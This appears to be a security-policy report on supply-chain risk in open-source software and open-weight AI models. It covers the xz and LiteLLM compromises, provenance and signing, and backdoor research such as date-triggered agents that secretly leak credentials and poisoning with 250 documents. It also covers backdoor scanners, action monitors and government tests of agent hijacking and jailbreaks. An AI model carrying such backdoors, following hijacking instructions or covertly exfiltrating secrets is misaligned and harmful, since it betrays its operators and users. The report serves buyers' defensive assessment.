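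### What the comparisons measure

In 2009, Guido Schryen compared the published flaws of eight open-source and nine closed-source packages and found no significant difference in severity. In half of his comparisons, flaws were disclosed more often in the open software, and in the rest he found no difference. In a separate study of patching, he concluded that the individual vendor's policy mattered more than whether the code was open.

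Other researchers have found differences, but not all of them favour open source. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that open-source vendors released patches faster. Sam Ransbotham, who studied two years of intrusion alerts from hundreds of companies, found that attackers exploited flaws in open-source software sooner and more widely. Google's Project Zero, which searches for unknown flaws, published repair times for the flaws it reported between 2019 and 2021. Linux developers took 25 days on average, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83.

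This evidence does not show which approach is more secure. A count of published flaws depends partly on how hard people looked, and it can leave out flaws that a closed supplier's staff find and fix without disclosing them. The researchers also compared well-known products, so a buyer can learn little from the results about a small library with one maintainer. Linux has thousands of contributors, many of them paid by large companies, so its quick repairs may be due more to funding than to openness.

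### Half a second in xz

The best-known backdoor in open-source software came from one of a project's maintainers. xz Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and for years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021 and became a co-maintainer after other accounts pressed Collin to accept more help. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could give an attacker control of affected machines.

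Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running performance tests when he noticed that remote logins took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, not the stable ones that most servers run.

Openness helped once Freund was suspicious, because he could trace the delay into the source code. But no reviewer had reported a problem before him, and he might not have noticed a faster backdoor. Part of the malicious code was missing from the public repository and appeared only in the packaged release, which Jia Tan had signed with a valid key.

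### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects applications to AI models from different companies, so it often has access to the keys for all of them. Many people install it unknowingly because other AI tools depend on it.

In March 2026 attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a scanner that checks software for security flaws. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had replaced its credentials after an earlier theft, but the intruder kept some access. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish altered versions of the scanner. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy, which exposed a credential for publishing LiteLLM packages. On 24 March the attackers used that credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed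 them.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers did not alter LiteLLM's public source code, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. Users noticed the attack because, as Trend Micro explains, a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it was stealing from.

Most reports say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, which is LiteLLM's figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI, the registry from which developers download Python packages, imposed the quarantine itself, so its record is probably the better one. Its other figures also contradict the shorter estimate. PyPI received the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when by LiteLLM's account the packages had been gone for more than half an hour. It also counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious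 versions, but at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installs of all versions combined.

The number of organisations affected is less certain. In August, CloudSEK listed more than 2,500 companies, and Hudson Rock (2026) traced stolen files to 2,488 corporate domains, but neither figure is a count of confirmed victims. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that its list shows whose systems the files appear to come from, and the list does not establish that anyone used the stolen credentials.

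Most of those organisations seem to have lost data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of them and found that 2,085 had files stolen before 24 March, which fits the Trivy breach. The other 103 had their first recorded theft on the day of the LiteLLM release. The number affected by LiteLLM could be higher, because some of the 2,085 may have installed it too. GitGuardian (2026) also notes that many stolen files contain nothing to identify their owner.

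The whole campaign appears to have exposed roughly 2,200 to 2,500 identifiable organisations, but nobody has published a reliable count for LiteLLM alone. A few individual cases are better documented. The Hacker News reports that the company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. The EU's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy breach to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

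### What a signature proves

Developers have several technical defences against such attacks. Each confirms a specific fact about a package, but not that its code is safe.

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed release | Someone with the signing key approved this exact file | Whether that person is honest, or stole the key |
| Trusted publishing | The upload came from the project's own build system | Whether an attacker controls the build system |
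| Build provenance | Which source and build process produced the package | Whether the source is safe |
| Software bill of materials | Which components and versions the supplier lists | Whether the list is complete and the components are sound |
| Pinned version with a checksum | The file is identical to the one the user chose earlier | Whether that file was safe in the first place |
| Independent rebuild | The package matches its published source | Whether the source contains a backdoor |

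Trusted publishing replaces long-lived passwords with credentials that a registry issues to a named build system and that expire within minutes. The attackers in March used a stolen long-lived credential, so trusted publishing would have blocked that method. LiteLLM adopted it afterwards and announced that it would also sign its container images (ready-to-run packages) and separate testing from release.

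On 21 October 2026 this new system "built, signed and published" a malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that the company accidentally made public in May. Staff quickly removed the file containing the key but never revoked it. In October an attacker used the key to take over an owner's account, override the project's protections and point the release system at malicious code. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to release more often.

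The malicious version stayed on PyPI for under two hours. The security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. Removing the package does not end such an attack, because stolen keys keep working until their owners revoke them.

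Build provenance is a verifiable record of where a package came from and how it was built. The main framework for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At its second build level, a hosted build service signs a record that names the source repository and the build process. The third level adds isolation, so that one build cannot tamper with another or reach the signing credentials.

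In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a popular set of web development tools. The packages carried valid provenance records, which SLSA (2026) explains were accurate because TanStack's real build process had produced the packages. Isolation at SLSA's third level would have blocked the route the attackers took, but it would not help against someone like Jia Tan, who had authority to change the source. Signatures on model weights have the same limit.

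In March, a utility with accurate software bills of materials could have used them to find copies of LiteLLM inside other tools. But some software downloads the newest version of each component whenever someone installs it, so a list made the day before may already be wrong.

Pinning prevents this by fixing the exact version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version automatically. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned components and was unaffected by the March attack. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses any version younger than a set age, such as three days. Both malicious LiteLLM releases were removed sooner than that. However, cooldowns also delay security fixes, unless the fixes bypass the setting, and they rely on somebody else to find the problem during the wait.

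### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Until recently, the main weakness in the "many eyes" argument was a shortage of skilled readers. AI has largely removed that shortage for widely used projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software within weeks of the project's launch in April 2026. Anthropic concluded that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

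Its public record of reports to open-source projects supports this. The November figures come from that record (Anthropic, 2026), and the May figures come from the same record as it stood in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

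Between those dates Anthropic disclosed about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. The share of disclosed flaws known to be patched doubled, but the number not known to be patched tripled. Some of these flaws were reported only recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic. Still, an attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws, and in Anderson's terms the defenders' search has not yet made the projects with unpatched flaws any harder to attack.

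Security technologist Bruce Schneier welcomed the findings but objected in June that almost none had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). By November the record included 733 public identifiers that outsiders can look up. Anthropic waits until a flaw's disclosure period ends to publish the details, so outsiders cannot yet check many of the rest.

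The volume of reports burdens maintainers. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and others have to sort real flaws from worthless reports. A Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) found that low-quality AI output affects large projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) warns that AI coding tools are also adding to the work users must do to keep components up to date.

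The companies that run the models can do some of this work themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. At least 95% of the raw findings therefore never reached a maintainer as a separate report.

Users also have less time to install a fix once it is public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. This weakens embargoes, under which developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a patch. LiteLLM (2026) says it now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry before publishing them. Teams with access can update early,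 but everyone else runs vulnerable code and cannot read the fix until it is published.

### Who pays for the repairs

Every user of an open-source library benefits when one of them pays to fix it, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Gordon and Loeb's model showed the same gap between private and public benefit for the utility, but here it is spread over thousands of firms. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep even as AI coding tools give their maintainers more to review.

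Open-source security does receive some funding. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that began in 2022 with funding from Microsoft and Google, supports the two security specialists who worked on PyPI's response to the March attack. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency spends public money on maintaining open-source software. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes a wider effort by the technology industry. In October 2026, a large share of websites went down, which drew attention to PHP, an open-source language that runs nearly 70% of websites. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) then argued for more support.

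The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places its main duties on companies that sell products containing open-source code, and far fewer on the volunteers who write it. Utilities and defence ministries can do something similar by contract, requiring a supplier to fix flaws in every open-source component it ships, whoever wrote it, and to offer each fix to the original project. The supplier then has to employ people who understand that code, and other users get the fixes for free.

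## Open model weights: what a buyer can and cannot check

A supplier's engineers can repair open-source code they did not write, because they can read it. An open-weight model gives them much less that they can read. The download is mostly numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that runs inputs through them. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed.

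Anyone can copy, run and change open model weights, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. In source code, a hidden second password appears as a line that a reviewer can question. A hidden rule in a model usually has no separate place in the weights, because training adjusts huge numbers of them at once and the same weights also produce the model's ordinary behaviour. Many developers also keep their training data and training code private, so the buyer cannot inspect how the model was made.

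Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Buyers can check for the first with malware scanners, which look for malicious code hidden in a model file that runs as soon as someone loads the model. These scanners cannot detect poisoned weights, because the weights contain no malicious program.

### What the operator gains and gives up

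With the weights on its own servers, the utility can run its language model on a network with no internet connection, so its maintenance notes and grid data stay on that network. It can also fine-tune the model on those notes. The model stays the same until the utility changes it, so earlier tests still apply, whereas the provider of a hosted model can replace it overnight. No supplier can switch the model off during a contract dispute or a war.

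Developers also find it harder to influence a test when the tester holds the weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Beijing company, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. The developer therefore could not see the questions or give the testers a better-behaved version than other customers received.

In exchange, the operator takes over work that a hosting company would otherwise do. A provider that learns of a new attack can retrain its model or add a filter for all its customers at once. An operator with a downloaded copy has to hear about the attack, find a newer version, and repeat its own tests and fine-tuning. A provider can also watch traffic from thousands of customers and may notice an attack on one before it reaches the next, while an offline operator has only its own logs. Before connecting an agent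 to real infrastructure, organisations should decide who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to NCSC guidance summarised by TechInformed.

The weights also need protection, because an intruder who reaches the server can alter or replace them, and the model may still pass a quick check. Hardware is another obstacle for small operators. Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, so running it requires many specialised chips.

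### Thirty thousand clean tests

Most buyers will start by testing the model. If it fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a buyer who sees no failures in *n* tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* (the "rule of three").

If the utility runs 30,000 maintenance notes through the model without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. At 500 notes a day, that could still mean up to one failure every 20 days on average. This estimate is useful if the test notes resemble the real ones.

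The calculation does not cover an attacker who chooses the input. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words, each drawn at random from a list of 10,000. There are 10¹⁶ such sequences, and a tester trying a million a second would need more than 300 years to try them all. The backdoored model could fail every time on the note the attacker writes, yet almost never on random notes.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built agents that behaved normally until the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. After that, the agents leaked the user's credentials while completing the task and did not mention it in their replies. On 18 standard benchmarks, the average scores of the poisoned versions of the larger model were within about half a percentage point of the original's. A buyer who tested such an agent before the chosen year would have found nothing wrong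 unless they set the date in its instructions forward.

Feeding a model's answers back to it as prompts can expose backdoors that ordinary prompting misses. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) planted backdoors in six open-weight models and tried 20 ordinary starting prompts on each. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. Using each answer as the next prompt, for up to ten steps, exposed backdoors in five of the six models, although each starting prompt worked only 19% of the time. If every prompt had the same, independent chance of working on every model, 20 prompts would catch a backdoored model about 99% of the time. The one complete miss therefore suggests that some backdoors resist the method much more than others.

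### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, given standard assumptions from cryptography, no test, however clever, can find every backdoor in certain models. They considered classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A utility might, for example, use a classifier in its control room to label power lines as safe or overloaded, and have no reason to trust the supplier that trained it.

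In the first construction, which works on any classifier, the supplier adds a hidden digital-signature check to an honest model. The check tests whether insignificant details of the input, such as the last decimal places of hundreds of voltage readings, contain a valid signature. Someone with the secret key can adjust those decimals to flip the model's answer from "overloaded" to "safe". Without the key, finding even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ would be as hard as forging a signature.

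This guarantee assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time and that the tester can only send inputs and look at outputs. A buyer who holds the weights can also inspect them, and might notice the extra machinery.

The second construction works even against a buyer who has the complete weights and the training data. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To tell the resulting model from a clean one, the buyer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, and not for large language models.

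The theorem allows for scanners that find many real backdoors, but it rules out a general test that could certify any model as clean. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that for a classifier from an untrusted party, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed".

They also examined two ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The first is to train the model further, but they showed how to make the signature-based backdoor survive this. The second is to add random noise to the input, which works better because it scrambles a signature hidden in the last decimal places. However, the operator has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger ones.

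*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) narrows the threat by showing that attackers who can install a trigger rule only through the labels on poisoned training examples cannot have a working rule that nobody else could reconstruct. The attack works only if the model can learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could then run the same training and learn it too.

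The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which a buyer lacks before an attack. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem. His proof also does not cover attackers who choose the training randomness or write the rule directly into the weights. The proof is therefore more reassuring about an outsider who poisons a data set than about a dishonest supplier, who controls the whole process.

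### How little poison it takes

An outsider may not need much access to the training data to poison a model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

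The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the text, as researchers had assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. The team found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

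A buyer therefore cannot assume that a model is safe from backdoors because its training set is large. But the backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model had less than a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters, so the figure of 250 may not hold for a model as large as Kimi K3.

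### What the best scanners catch

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often outputs its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out recurring fragments, measures how each one changes the model's attention and output, then tests the ten most suspicious on ordinary prompts.

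The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code when triggered. The scanner can work without the exact trigger because a fragment is often enough. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger worked about half the time.

These are good results for a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. However, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in 18. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the clues the method uses.

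Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's method on such a backdoor and found only weak signs of memorised poisoned training data (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). Their own method trains a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitator learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger.

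Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The method ranks groups of prompts, and a score of 1 means that the most relevant groups came out on top. It scored 0.78 on this backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. On a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers also included a few groups related to the triggers among the 518 they used. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a real auditor could not be sure of that.

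A buyer who receives a modified version of a model they already trust can also compare the two sets of weights. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, wrote a script that summarises the differences on one page, then gave a language model that page and a description of what the update was supposed to change. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. It caught none of the 48 backdoored updates that came as adapters, small add-ons that many developers use instead of changing all the weights. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of a web address.

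The main tests used a model with only 270 million parameters and an attacker who did not know about the method. Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a simple script reading the same page. Comparing the old and new models' outputs on six sample tasks caught 46 of the 47 backdoors, and 41 of the 48 in adapters.

False alarms also matter more when backdoors are rare. If one update in 1,000 contained a backdoor, a scanner with Bulut's rates would flag about 23 updates per 1,000, and on average fewer than one of those would contain a backdoor. So an operator would need a second, slower check before rejecting a supplier.

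All these researchers tested backdoors that they or other researchers had planted. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's trigger from a known harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Nobody knows how many real backdoors the scanners would miss.

Attempts to remove a backdoor may also fail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove one, although a more specialised method helped in the models tested. It also reports that simple detectors reading a model's internal activity could identify when a backdoor was about to act, at least in controlled experiments. An operator needs the weights to install such a detector, which is a further advantage of open models.

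The operator can also check an agent's actions without looking inside the model. Pallakonda and colleagues put a monitor between their agents and the tools they used. The test repeated a single malicious action, which the monitor caught every time, and the monitor wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. At that rate, a control room whose agents made 1,000 legitimate tool requests a day would get about 17 false alarms daily.

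### What a signature on the weights would have to cover

Inspecting the finished weights is not conclusive, so a buyer can also ask how they were made. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) recommends tracking signed build records and file digests instead of relying on benchmark scores alone.

A digest is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different digest. The developer signs the digest, and the buyer computes it again from the downloaded file and compares the two. If the utility repeats this check whenever the model starts, it will also detect whether an intruder has swapped the file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025.

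As with software packages, a signature covers only one exact file. Compressing or fine-tuning a model produces a new file, which needs a new signature and a record linking it to the old file. CAISI, for example, tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because the developer seemed to serve that version to its own users.

To support a claim that nobody tampered with the model, the records would have to cover every step that shaped the file:

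- the starting weights, if the developer built on another model;
- the training data, with a digest for each file and the order in which the model saw them;
- the training code and settings, for the first round of training and every later one;
- the random numbers used in training;
- any compression or conversion before release.

The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. They suggest that the buyer could supply these numbers, that the developer could prove it drew them fairly, or that several parties could generate them together, which keeps them fair as long as one party is honest. Cryptographic methods could then prove that the developer ran the agreed training, although producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself.

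With full records, outsiders can repeat part of a model's training. The developers of Pythia, a family of open research models, published their code and intermediate versions, which allowed Souly and colleagues to resume training one model from its halfway point. An auditor could rerun randomly chosen stretches of training in the same way, although small numerical differences between chips can prevent an exact match.

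A product with accurate records can still be compromised, as the TanStack packages were. If the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, the records would list them like any others. Somebody would still have to search the data to find them, but commercial developers have reasons to keep it private, including competition and copyright lawsuits. A realistic compromise is to let an auditor examine the data in confidence.

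### Three government assessments

Few operators can do this testing themselves, so public assessments matter. CAISI has published assessments of several Chinese models, including one it did with the UK's AISI. The three assessments in the table all cover models whose weights anyone can now download.

| | DeepSeek R1-0528 (September 2025) | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
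| **Resistance to hijacking** | 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions | No successful hijacking with public attacks | No result |
| **Safeguards against misuse** | Answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (US models: 8%) | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 exploit-writing tasks | Did not prevent attempts to write exploits or attack networks |
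| **Evidence of deliberate tampering** | No result | No result | No result |

The first assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in its tests. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

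CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, malicious task and route, such as an email or a calendar entry. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. CAISI tested the US models with their providers' extra safeguards switched on and the open models without any. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between a hosted service and an unprotected download, but it does not isolate the quality of the model itself.

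The assessment also shows the value of an outside check. The developer, Z.ai, had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote. Z.ai had published no results for hijacking, cyber capability or safeguards.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is narrower. The institutes tested the model before Moonshot released its weights, and the model's hosting arrangements limited them to a few cyber tests. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed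 the network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

These scores mainly indicate how much the model could help an attacker. A buyer can learn little from them, or from the model's safeguards against misuse, about whether a utility can use it safely. Control-room staff are not trying to write malware, and an army's cyber unit may prefer a model that does not refuse to write it. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals.

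Resistance to hijacking matters much more to a utility whose agent reads contractors' notes. But a model's level of resistance does not show whether the supplier sabotaged it. DeepSeek's poor results could simply mean that the company put little effort into defending against these attacks, and a supplier that had planted a backdoor would want its model to look secure. Evidence of tampering would have to come from a working trigger, poisoned training data or an unexplained change to the weights.

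Staff from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, were among the test teams for a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). CAISI could draw on this experience to add a backdoor scan to future assessments, although a clean result would be only as reliable as the scanners.

CAISI also has an institutional interest in the results of its tests. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary welcomed the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The GLM-5.2 assessment is somewhat reassuring, because CAISI reported that a Chinese model had withstood every public hijacking attack tested. The UK's participation in the Kimi K3 tests also helps.

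### Open weights in defence

Armed forces have especially strong reasons to want the weights, because a ship or a forward base may lose its connection and classified data cannot go to an outside company's servers. A ministry that holds the weights can fine-tune the model on secret material and keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. Allies can also test the same file and compare results.

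The main objection to using a public model is that the enemy can download it too, and then rehearse attacks in private without first having to steal the weights, as the thief did in the control-room example. Fine-tuning changes the ministry's copy, but probably not enough to protect it, since many attacks in the agent-hijacking contest worked on models from different companies. Flaws in a model are also harder to repair than flaws in open-source code. Maintainers can fix a bug in code by changing a few lines, but a model may need retraining, and then every holder has to install and test the new version.

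CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, so a ministry that rules out Chinese models may have to accept a weaker one. Banning a supplier, as the United States has banned DeepSeek from defence systems, removes the risk that this supplier planted something in the model, but poisoned web pages could still affect any developer that trains on public text.

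Whether developers should release powerful weights is a separate question from whether a ministry should use them, because declining to use a published model does not stop anyone else from using it. Publication helps hostile forces as well as friendly ones, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutions, described a military intelligence tool that they had built on Meta's Llama model. That November, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors. Decisions about release matter more as open models become more capable, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports AISI's finding that the gap in cyber capability between open and closed models shrank in 2026.

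A ministry can avoid part of this trade-off by paying a closed developer to install a model on the ministry's own servers. This allows offline use and a fixed version without giving the enemy a copy. The contract should also let the ministry run its own scans, keep the model if the supplier withdraws, and have an auditor examine the training records. A small water company could not negotiate such terms and would depend on published checks by others.

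## Voluntary standards and certificates

A small water company that cannot test an AI model can still ask the supplier for a certificate. The assurance it provides depends on how demanding the standard is, who checked the supplier, and whether the check covered the product the company is buying.

### From committee to certificate

Companies that will have to follow a standard usually help to write it. ETSI, a European standards body whose members include equipment makers, software companies and governments, publishes EN 304 223, a standard for AI security. It builds on guidelines from the NCSC and CISA and on a voluntary UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI first issued it as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards organisations then voted to approve it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's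 *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, and it became a European Standard in December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies are not obliged to follow EN 304 223, although European law gives certain other standards a special legal status.

In the United States, NIST drafts its guidance in public. More than 6,500 people joined the community that helped it prepare guidance on AI and cybersecurity, and on its *Concept Note* page for a planned profile on critical infrastructure, NIST invites every sector and every part of the supply chain to take part. Large AI developers can more easily pay staff to attend the meetings than water companies can. The developers' engineers know what is practical, but they also have a reason to keep the wording loose.

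ISO, the international standards organisation, writes standards but does not issue certificates. A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, hires a certification body. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check whether certifiers are competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certifiers of AI management systems need to know and do. Accreditation is not compulsory, so a buyer should check whether the certifier has it.

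The auditors first review the company's documents. On a second visit they interview staff and check a sample of records, and the company corrects any serious failings before it receives the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. The company pays for the audits, which gives the certifier a reason to keep its client happy.

A certificate lists the company, the standard, the dates and the scope. The scope might cover only one product or office, and a utility could easily overlook that its control-room tool is not included. The auditors' findings usually stay private. A supplier may also replace its AI model several times before the certificate expires.

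### A process or a product

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard that requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, choose controls, check that they work and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company explains in a "statement of applicability" which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest. A company can meet the standard without showing that its model resists any particular attack.

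Anthropic and Google both held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by the end of 2025. In that year's agent-hijacking contest, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both certificates could still have been sound, because the auditors examined how the companies managed AI rather than how well their models resisted attacks.

A product standard sets requirements for the thing the buyer installs. The IEC 62443 series for industrial equipment includes both process and product standards. One part covers the supplier's development process, and another lists technical requirements for components, such as how a controller identifies its users. A laboratory can test a controller against the component requirements and fail it if it does not meet them.

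Buyers of AI need evidence about both the product and the supplier's processes. A test result applies to the version that the laboratory tested, and the supplier may release a new version a month later. A good process makes the supplier more likely to test that version too, and to act when an outsider reports a flaw. But no widely used product standard yet sets a pass mark for an agent's resistance to hijacking, so current AI certificates mostly cover processes.

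### The AI documents and their status

Some of the documents that suppliers and consultants cite are unfinished, and their names have changed. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so NIST's Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile.

| Document | What it contains | Status | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
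| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A general method for managing AI risks | In use since January 2023, under revision | None from NIST |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Security goals for AI, ranked by priority | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | None |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Security controls adapted to AI | Outline of one volume, January 2026 | None |
| NIST critical-infrastructure profile | Planned guidance for operators | Concept note, April 2026 | None |
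| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI | Published December 2023 | Yes, usually for three years |
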